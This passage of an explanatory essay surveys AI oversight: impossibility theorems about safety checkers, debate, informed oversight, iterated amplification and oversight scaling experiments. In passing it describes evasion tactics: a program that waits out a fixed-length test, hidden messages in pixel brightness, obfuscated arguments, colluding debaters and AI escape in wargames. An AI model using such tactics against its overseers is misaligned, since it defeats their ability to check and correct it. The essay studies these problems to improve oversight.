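He also examined 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step trial wrongly passed 30.2%, and a 32-step trial only 0.2%. Trials of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

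The result is encouraging for accidental faults. But a program can defeat any trial of fixed length by counting until the trial is over and then opening the safe, and an agent that wanted to get past the gatekeeper would write such a program. The model also treats the forbidden operation as a single, well-defined event, while harm is usually harder to define.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

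In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also a preprint, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a certificate of safety still holds after a system changes its own code. He describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. For a broad class of such rules, he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

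He concludes from this that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can determine in advance whether its next version will be, unless the system has stopped changing in any way that matters. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program has the desired property if it answers every input, and the rule turns it into one that answers at most one input. A program that has the property is therefore certain to lose it, which we can predict without any calculation. The only remaining question is whether the first version had the property, and that is Rice's original problem.

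The argument would work under a different rule. Suppose a program is harmless today but stores a description of another program T and an input I. Its next version will run T on I and then do harm. The program stays harmless only if T never halts on I, so no general method can determine whether it will.

Even then, the result only excludes a method that works for every program. A chess program could keep adding openings to its library forever, and its makers could still prove that it will only make legal moves if every move must pass a filter the program can't alter. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that his theorem need not apply if makers restrict the changes a system can make to itself, though the system then loses some of its capacity to improve. Makers could also pause the system after each change to check the new version, but this takes time.

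He then considers having a second AI certify the first, a third certify the second, and so on. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it audits can examine only part of that system's behaviour, so the system could misbehave in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem would itself be a self-modifying general AI and would need a certificate too, so the last supervisor in the chain is always uncertified, however long the chain is.

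Both parts of this argument depend on assumptions that makers could reject. A weak supervisor need not rely on samples of behaviour, because it can read the code. A child can see, without trying every number, that a program that doubles whole numbers will never output an odd one. A strong supervisor need not modify itself. Its makers could freeze one version and spend years verifying it. This might be very hard, but no theorem proves it impossible. Even if every supervisor in the tower does keep changing, the theorem does not determine how often the tower would fail. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that whether a particular system goes wrong is an empirical question.

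### Guarantees and odds

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the much broader claim that the control problem has no solution, and that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and thinks partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake.

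Part of Yampolskiy's case is about the burden of proof. He says computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but nobody has shown that the control problem is. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling the problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute.

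Yampolskiy also considers what kind of control people could want, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it infers that she probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes her to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do her good. He argues that no arrangement offers both control and safety, because people in control may give foolish or malicious orders, and people cannot protect themselves from a machine that is in control. However, people can misuse anything they control. This is a reason to be careful about who gives the orders, but it does not show that a machine could not follow them.

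Yampolskiy's best-known argument compares permanent control of a superintelligence to perpetual motion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, including his, into their premises. On the podcast, he argued that such control would take a "perpetual safety machine". This would be the most complex software ever written, and it would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while the system kept learning, changing its code and dealing with malicious people. There would be no second attempt if a failure killed everyone. Formal verification never reaches complete certainty, and a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code elsewhere.

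The theorems about programs rule out a universal test for safety, but people can still prove many individual programs safe. The comparison with perpetual motion is therefore misleading. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, so a physicist can reject a design without looking at it.

The other premises are better as reasons to expect failure than as proof of it. If the chance of losing control is 1% every year, the chance of losing it at some point in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and over a long enough time failure becomes practically certain. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Control is not guaranteed in either case, but in the second it probably lasts forever.

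Whether the risk would fall like this is an empirical question, and Yampolskiy may well be right to be pessimistic, because more capable systems might find new ways to escape faster than people block the old ones. Koçak and colleagues compare his argument with that of Yann LeCun, who expects people to keep up. LeCun argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures and that everyone would have an AI assistant to filter out manipulation by other AIs. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. The two differ mainly over how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures, and computability theory can't settle either question.

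### A limit on every overseer

None of these proofs depends on how intelligent the overseer is. Even a superintelligence could not write a perfect test for harm, since HaltHarm would defeat its test in the same way. The agent doesn't need to be intelligent either, because the Goldbach program is only a few lines long. The theorems therefore don't show that overseers lose control because they are less intelligent than the agent.

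Suppose a superintelligence wants to contain one human prisoner who has paper and a pencil. He can carry out any program by hand, he responds to the state of the world, and he can harm people. He therefore meets the assumption Alfonseca and colleagues make about a superintelligence, and by their reasoning no superintelligence could contain him. Yet ordinary prisons hold people fairly well, with guards no more intelligent than the prisoners. A prison wall works without predicting what he will do, but it also stops him from doing many harmless things, which the definition of containment doesn't allow.

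Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must have roughly m bits itself, so a small checker can't be infallible about much larger programs. This result comes closest to comparing an overseer with an agent, but it concerns their memory rather than their intelligence, and an overseer who needs more memory can buy it.

An overseer's intelligence affects her ability to find a proof that a particular program is safe, which these theorems don't address. A less intelligent overseer will find fewer proofs, and a more intelligent agent can write programs whose safety she can't determine, even if a proof exists. But the agent could supply the proof, so that she would only have to check it.

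## Judging work one could not have produced

An overseer who only has to check an agent's work may still need the expertise to produce it. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from a man who merely claims to be one, and concludes that only another doctor could. If he is right, an overseer can never judge work that requires expertise she lacks, and she will not recognise a harmful plan even when she reads it.

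The American philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), he considered a novice who hears two experts disagree. She can weigh their arguments, find out which other experts agree with them, check their credentials, consider what each stands to gain, and compare their past records. Records help even if she understands nothing about the experts' methods. For example, she can check whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted, even if she couldn't have calculated the date herself.

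Most of this evidence is weaker when the expert is a more capable machine. The only other experts may be machines too, and the machine's interests are what the overseer is trying to find out. A machine that planned a treacherous turn would also have an excellent record until it was too late. The remaining evidence is the experts' arguments. Goldman thought a novice could learn something even from a debate she only half understood, for instance if one expert kept rebutting the other and got no answer. But he warned that a quick and polished performance may come from practice at performing.

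### Checking and doing

The main reason for hope is that checking work is often easier than doing it. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but to check a finished one, you only need to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the printed digits are unchanged. A child could do this for a puzzle she could not have solved, and the check would work regardless of who solved it or why.

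Suppose the power company's system proposes a thirty-year plan for the national grid. The engineer has no list of checks that would establish that the plan is good. Its success depends on future prices, weather and elections, and she won't learn how it turned out until she has retired. Its worst flaw may be something it leaves out. She could check the arithmetic on every page and still know little about whether the country should adopt the plan.

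Most work lies between these two cases, and a small change can move it from one to the other. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku with many solutions but hands over only some of the digits. The overseer can't easily tell whether those digits belong to a full solution. She could solve the puzzle herself, but her solution would probably be different. This difficulty would remain even if she were more intelligent than the agent, because the agent had a thought that she did not.

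### Flaws that only the agent knows about

The American AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Developers often train an agent by rewarding what an overseer likes, so the agent learns to produce work that looks good to her. If the agent has information about a flaw that the overseer can't see in the work itself, she will reward the flawed version as much as a sound one.

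The overseer can easily fix the problem with the partial Sudoku by requiring the remaining digits before she gives any reward. Arbital has a harder example, in which the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An agent could hide a message by slightly changing the brightness of selected pixels, and the picture would look the same to her. She would have to reward pictures with and without messages equally, so she couldn't teach the agent to leave the messages out.

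An honest agent can't help the overseer much here. It could prove that the Sudoku digits were right by showing the rest of the solution, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no message in any possible code. If there is a message, though, anyone who knows the code can prove it by reading it out. One remedy is to inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its work, but then the overseer has to understand how the agent thinks. Another is to find somebody who can expose the message and has a reason to.

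### A weak verifier and a strong prover

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has long dealt with a weak verifier who must decide whether to believe a much stronger prover, who may lie whenever it helps. The verifier's position is close to the overseer's, and some of the results are surprisingly favourable to the verifier.

In a standard example, you are colour-blind and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to you have different colours. You put both behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether you swapped. Your friend will always know if the colours differ, but otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, you can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even though you can't see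 the difference.

The trick works because you know how the coin landed and your friend doesn't. It also requires a claim precise enough to test this way. "This plan would be good for the country" is too vague, so researchers looked for a method that could also use an ordinary person's judgement.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed that two equally capable AI systems should argue in front of a human judge. Both see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game many times. Once trained, a system could answer questions without a debate each time.

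In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first system, says Alaska. Bob, the second, says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument, which each side steers towards the other's weakest point. She does not have to think of the passport or the express service herself, or compare every destination.

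The proposal's central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each system does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. The judge could therefore get honest work out of agents without knowing their aims.

The judge may have to do very little to settle a dispute over a sum. Suppose 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, but Alice claims the total is 50,007. The judge doesn't have time to add them all up.

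1. Alice has to state the sum of each half of the list. The two sums must add up to 50,007, or the judge will see the mistake at once.
2. The true sums are 24,600 and 25,400, so at least one of Alice's must be false. She gives 24,600 and 25,407.
3. Bob contests the second half, which contains 512 numbers. Alice must now split it in the same way and give two sums that add up to 25,407.
4. They continue with 256 numbers, then 128, and so on. After ten halvings, a single number is left.
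5. Alice has to claim that this number is, say, 48. The judge looks at the list and sees 41.

The judge has done ten small additions and looked up one number. With about a million numbers, she would have needed only ten more additions. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true sums at every step, and Bob would have lost no matter which halves he contested.

### What perfect debaters could settle

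Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe the limits of this approach. They modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Complexity theorists usually treat such calculations as feasible.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a written proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?", asked of grids of any size, is in NP because the solution is the proof. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A written proof of a forced win would apparently have to cover a vast number of possible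 games.

"AI Safety via Debate" proved that for any problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer in a polynomial number of turns if both debaters play perfectly. With a single written proof, such a judge could settle only problems in NP. Nearly all experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all.

The extra power comes from the replies. If only Alice speaks, she needs to say something that convinces the judge, but if Bob may answer, what she says must still convince the judge whatever he replies. Each further turn adds another layer of possible replies, and a debate whose length may grow with the question can decide every problem in PSPACE. In Go, for example, a beginner who can't judge a single move can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

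Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE if the verifier chooses its questions well. So it isn't obvious why the judge needs two debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that Shamir's theorem holds for precisely defined calculations but fails in general when some steps depend on a "black box", a source of answers whose workings nobody can write down. Human judgement is such a source, and competition between provers still works with it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents single-prover methods for such calculations, so two debaters may not always be necessary.

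The theorem leaves open how much of the judge's time a debate would take. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debate can settle a question, the number of items the judge needs to inspect grows with the logarithm of the question's length, as in the disputed sum, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of items.

Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy. The theorem assumes that the judge evaluates every simple step correctly and that the debaters play perfectly, however much computation this takes. Most of the later theory addresses the second assumption, because real debaters have limited computing power.

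### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the disputed sum, Bob knew which half to contest because he could add up both halves himself. If he had known that the total was wrong but not which half contained the mistake, he would have had to guess at each of the ten halvings. His chance of reaching the false number would have been 1 in 1,024, so Alice would almost always have won.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests with human debaters and judges on questions such as how a ball on a string behaves. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

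Their simplest example uses a 617-digit number known as RSA-2048. Quick tests prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. Alice claims that it has no factors. She splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below a certain size and none above it. Bob knows that one claim is false but not which one. If he could always identify the false one, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, which would break a widely used kind of encryption. So he can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere.

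But Alice can give the same answer to a sound argument. If Bob presents a correct proof that the number has factors, she can reply that one of its steps is wrong, though she can't locate it. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge tell their arguments apart, because every step of Bob's is correct and so is almost every step of Alice's.

A judge could probably spot the deception in this case, since everybody knows that factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano describe how a liar can construct such an argument. She picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if her answer were wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something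 true or has collected many plausible falsehoods from which she can argue for almost anything.

A judge who distrusts every long argument that a single mistake would ruin will also distrust many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano examined two honest arguments that each had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument was written out. If an argument needs a hundred steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, independently of the others, she should be only about 37% sure of the conclusion.

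This removes much of the theorem's expected benefit. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify themselves. In complexity theory, this is roughly NP again, but with a checker that can use randomness. They add that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in a claim they could never justify step by step, because they rely on concepts and instincts built up over years. A capable machine may have a lot of knowledge of this kind.

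### Two replies

One reply is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater, Alice, must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Alice has to explain every subclaim, so she can't hide a mistake in an unexplained one, and Bob can find any mistake by reading through the argument. The honest side needs only polynomial time even if the liar has unlimited time. A language model could draft a contract of any length this way, and a human would have to judge only a fixed number of its sentences.

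The number of human answers needed can be large even though it is fixed. People disagree about matters of judgement, so one version of the method has the judge put the same question to people many times and estimate how often they would say yes. Even if a change of one percentage point in their answers can change the probability of the conclusion by at most one point, the formula in the paper requires about 20 million answers. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, since the theorem only requires that the number not grow with the length of the work.

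The more serious limitation is that debate requires a complete argument that humans can check and that is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while its translation into steps a person could judge is far too long to produce. The debaters also have to predict human verdicts accurately, and those verdicts have to be reliable.

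*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the efficiency of halving. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that subclaim. She scores points if she is right. The available points grow each round, so the last round, which a human judges, counts most.

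Suppose that Alice splits a false claim into 20 subclaims, one of them false, and that neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 95% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is nearly right and she gains little by contesting it. Bob lost under the old rules because he couldn't find the false subclaim, but now Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates, and she can't. According to the theorem, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average winnings low this way without vastly more computing power than she has.

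For an honest Alice to win, she must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose she argues that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is really the other way is at most 4%, however many studies there are. By contrast, a proof with a hundred steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, could be almost certain to contain a mistake.

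An unstable argument loses even if its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since an overseer who can't tell a fragile truth from an obfuscated lie should accept neither. But some of the claims that matter most to the overseer are fragile. "Nothing in this plan is harmful" is false if even one clause is harmful, so it resembles the hundred-step proof more than the survey of studies. For such claims, an overseer using this method may reject honest and dishonest plans alike.

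The amount of computation is also a concern. In the proof, the limit on Bob's computing power rises more than eightfold with each subclaim he has to consider at once. This is manageable with two or three subclaims, but with thirty the factor is more than 10^27. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which invalidated the main theorem until three new co-authors found and corrected the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler method for the same class of stable problems, with a stronger guarantee that does not depend on one side committing to a strategy first. It does not extend the method to fragile arguments.

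### Experiments before 2026

None of this theory establishes that a person can judge a real debate. In the earliest experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small neural network as the judge instead of a person. They trained it to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its dots, chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then named different digits, one of them correct, and took turns revealing dots. The network favoured the right digit in 88.9% of these debates. The figure fell to 74.4% when the lying debater didn't have to name a digit in advance, because it could change its answer as the dots appeared. The debaters couldn't lie about the dots themselves, which made honesty easier to reward.

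Studies with language models mostly kept that arrangement but replaced the picture with a text. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read, apart from verified quotations the debaters could show. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering the question directly.

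The difference matters because a debater with a text hidden from the judge can settle a dispute by quoting it, but a debater whose only advantage is better reasoning may have nothing to quote.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how a weaker model's success at overseeing a stronger one changes with the gap in ability between them, using ratings like those of chess players. Debate worked better than the three other games tested, but the weaker model's success declined in all four as the stronger model improved.

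### The newest experiments

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far of a gap in ability, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote a hundred pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Neither copy had a text that the judge could not see. The five experiments used 507 human judges in total, none of them experts, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

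For comparison, some judges took part in a "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People, with a weighted vote | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

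Debate helped people but consultancy did not, even though the same model argued in both formats, which supports the idea that the benefit comes from having an opponent. But 58% accuracy is far from reliable oversight, since random guessing would be right half the time. The judges' accuracy on a related question that the debate had not covered also rose, from 51% to 58%, but this could easily be chance.

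The results for AI judges are less encouraging. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant, but in most settings debate did not help the models as it had helped people. Voting and discussion among AI judges did not reliably help either. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, a minority that was right gave in to the majority more often than a minority that was wrong, though the opposite happened in more varied panels. Developers could never afford human judges for every debate in training, so they would have to rely heavily on AI judges.

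The weakest judges may need a different method. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. One proposed explanation is that a weak judge is confused by two sophisticated opponents. This is plausible, and it is a problem for debate, which was meant to help weak judges. But a method that relies on cooperation offers less protection if both models try to mislead the judge.

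Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but researchers have only recently tested it seriously for that purpose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concludes that a critic's arguments help a weaker judge give better rewards to a stronger model's answers. Carro and colleagues cite two further studies from 2026. In one, training through debate before a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, debate training led to less cheating for reward than a standard method in which an AI system gives the feedback. The theory would predict both outcomes, because debaters learn to argue whatever persuades the judge, which is the truth only to the extent that the judge can recognize it.

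### Does the truth have an advantage?

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues themselves worried that people might believe whichever side told them what they already thought. Later research on persuasion has added another reason for concern.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported experiments with 6,923 people. The participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could earn cash prizes. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved ratings by a further 4.6 points. Letting the debaters practise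 against the AI and study what it would have said did not significantly improve their results.

The AI's advantage also extended to donations. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3. The effects on opinions mostly wore off, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But an overseer who has to approve something within ten minutes would decide before the effect faded.

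The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experimental groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

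If this holds for overseers, a claim gains no advantage from being true. But the participants heard only one side, with nobody there to point out the false claims, so the experiment resembles a consultancy, where Carro and colleagues also found that people learned nothing. In a debate, an equally fast and persuasive opponent would be there to point them out, and a liar who made 37 claims would give that opponent more to attack. The participants were also discussing policies, where changing one's mind is not necessarily a mistake.

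For debate to work, one refuted claim has to be enough to lose. Otherwise the liar can make new claims faster than anyone can answer them. Irving and colleagues propose such a rule but acknowledge that human judges might find it unintuitive and need explicit instructions to follow it. A judge who hears one moving point and one false one from the same debater may still believe the first. Length limits should also help, since they removed the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment.

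Debate most clearly favors the truth when it ends in something the judge can check. Suppose a second system disputes the proposal to cut off the substation, and the two narrow their disagreement to whether a line is carrying more than its rated load. The engineer can read the meter to find out. If they disagree about how the public would react to a blackout, she has only her own opinion, and both systems may be much better at influencing it than she is at forming it. The thirty-year plan would lead to many disputes of this second kind.

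The judge also needs the two systems to be real opponents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. The rules make one side's win the other's loss, but that prevents collusion only if the systems' goal is to win debates. Two copies of the same model, with the same hidden aim, might both prefer to keep a flaw from her.

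## Using capable machines to oversee more capable ones

Two debaters may share a hidden aim, so an overseer would prefer a helper that she has good reason to trust. The easiest helper to trust is one only slightly more capable than she is, because she can still check most of its work. It would be far less capable than a superintelligence, but it could help her check a slightly more capable system, which could help her check the next one, and so on. If this works, she could eventually oversee a system much more intelligent than she is.

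Machine helpers would also make up for a shortage of human time. Suppose people can inspect one in every thousand of an agent's actions, and the agent needs five harmful actions to do serious damage. The chance that people inspect none of the five is 0.999^5, or about 99.5%. If helpers work as fast as the agent, they could inspect every action before it takes effect.

### Iterated amplification

The best-known plan of this kind is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They wanted to train agents for tasks such as designing a transit system, where no person can do the whole job or judge the result, and the design would take years to prove good or bad. Developers could instead train the agent on something quicker to measure, such as whether users say they are satisfied, but the agent might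 learn to manipulate the users.

The method assumes that a person can split a task into clear smaller parts and do the smallest ones herself. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of securing a computer network. One person can't secure a large network, but she can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. If she and her helpers keep splitting the work, they eventually reach tasks as small as deciding whether one line in a log looks suspicious.

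Call the person H and the agent X. Training then works like this:

1. H receives a question that is too hard for her.
2. She thinks of a smaller question that would help, and a copy of X answers it. She repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. She combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train X to give this final answer directly, without the smaller questions.
5. H starts again with another question and the improved X.

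Steps 2 and 3 are the "amplification", because H and several copies of X can do more together than X can alone. At first X answers at random, so it learns to answer only the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then use X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn.

Suppose that H always consults two copies of X and that training reproduces the team's answers perfectly. After one round, X is as good as one person. After two rounds it is as good as a team of three (H and two copies), after three rounds a team of seven, and after n rounds a team of 2^n − 1. Twenty rounds would give X the abilities of about a million people working together, without anyone having to assemble them.

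H falls further and further behind X, but the team she leads is always slightly more capable than the agent it is training. If the plan works, the team never has to judge an agent more capable than itself.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small mathematical tasks. In one, X was given a rule for rearranging 64 objects and had to work out where a given object would be after up to 64 rearrangements. You can split a question about 64 rearrangements by asking where the object would be after 32, then where an object starting from there would be after 32 more. After six halvings, the question is about a single rearrangement, which anyone can look up in the rule.

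X learned all five tasks almost as fast as an agent trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of split questions from outside, while the other agent needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting instead of people, on tasks that the researchers already knew how to split. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split interesting real tasks.

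The thirty-year plan for the power grid would be a good test. The engineer could ask separate questions about demand, fuel prices and storms. But the plan's worst flaw might be that two regions rely on the same gas pipeline as their emergency supply. Each region's part would look fine on its own, and no one would find the flaw without thinking to ask about both together.

### What each step must preserve

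The plan depends on an argument by induction, which proves something for the first case and then proves that each case carries it over to the next. Call a system trustworthy if it honestly tries to do what its overseer wants, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. The argument then needs three claims:

- The person who starts the chain is trustworthy.
- If an agent is trustworthy, so is a team made up of the person and copies of that agent.
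- If the team is trustworthy, so is the next agent, which learns from the team.

If all three are true, every agent in the chain is trustworthy, however capable it becomes.

The claim about teams doesn't hold for all teams. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge in Tennessee turned knobs to keep needles within a set range. Most of them didn't know that they were enriching uranium for an atomic bomb, so their good intentions couldn't affect whether it was built. A million helpers who each answer one small question might be in the same position.

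Defenders of amplification reply that a harmful aim has to come from somewhere, such as a search for whatever scores well. If the team only splits questions in ways its members understand, there may be no such search. The dispute is then about whether difficult thinking can always be split that way. Suppose a bridge that requires calculus has to be designed by a relay of workers who know only arithmetic, each of whom works for one day and leaves notes for the next. Either one of them learns calculus from the notes in a day, or they all follow steps they don't understand. Companies build airliners that no single employee fully understands, but their engineers have years to learn their part of the job.

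The claim about training depends on what the next agent learns from the team. If it copies the team's answers exactly, it copies their honesty too. But exact copying is very hard, even for a more intelligent agent. A person, for example, can't imitate a pocket calculator without pencil and paper. An inexact copy might differ from the original in ways that no overseer notices.

In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the agent to copy the team, but they suspected that in many important uses the team would score the agent's work instead. The agent would then learn to produce whatever looks good to the team, which brings back the informed oversight problem. The team would still be better placed to oversee the agent than a lone human, because it is more capable than the agent and could inspect the agent's reasoning.

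### How failures add up

A long chain may be unreliable even if each step usually works. If there are ten steps and each has a 95% chance of preserving trustworthiness, the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With fourteen steps it falls below half.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. If all ten would fail in the same circumstances, say because every system in the chain has the same blind spot, the chain works 95% of the time. If no two would ever fail in the same circumstances, their chances of failure add up, and the chain works only 50% of the time. So dependence between the steps could make 60% too low or too high.

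The steps are also unlikely to be equally reliable, which probably matters more. Later steps involve systems that people understand less well, and a flaw that gets past an early check can weaken every overseer after it. If the first step has a 95% chance of success and that chance falls by five percentage points with each step, the chance that all ten succeed is about 3%.

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by using several and taking a vote. If three helpers each independently give a bad answer 1% of the time, at least two will be wrong on the same question only about 0.03% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them achieves very little.

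Voting is also harder when a question has many good answers. Three planners, even if all are honest, might propose different plans for the grid and would then have to discuss them and agree on one. If one planner is dishonest and much more capable than the others, it may persuade them to accept its plan. The method therefore works best with helpers of similar ability that were built in different ways.

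### Measuring the chain

Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to quantify such a chain in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In each oversight game, they gave every model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an agent. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model gives better answers.

They proposed that skill at a game follows a curve with three parts. If g is a model's general rating, its rating E in the game is

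- E₁, if g is below some threshold g₁;
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂;
- E₂, if g is above g₂.

The number α measures how much general ability helps in that game. One test of the curve used a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models play badly, and stronger models play steadily better. But once a model learns to bring the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 whenever it can, more intelligence doesn't improve its play.

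An overseer wants a game in which her skill keeps rising with general ability while the agent's soon levels off. The four oversight games varied a lot in this. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the agent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's and each game uses its best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
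|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing two debaters | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, agents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, agents hardly do | 9.4% |

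None of the four games comes close to being a reliable method at this gap. Debate seems to do much better than the other three, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.
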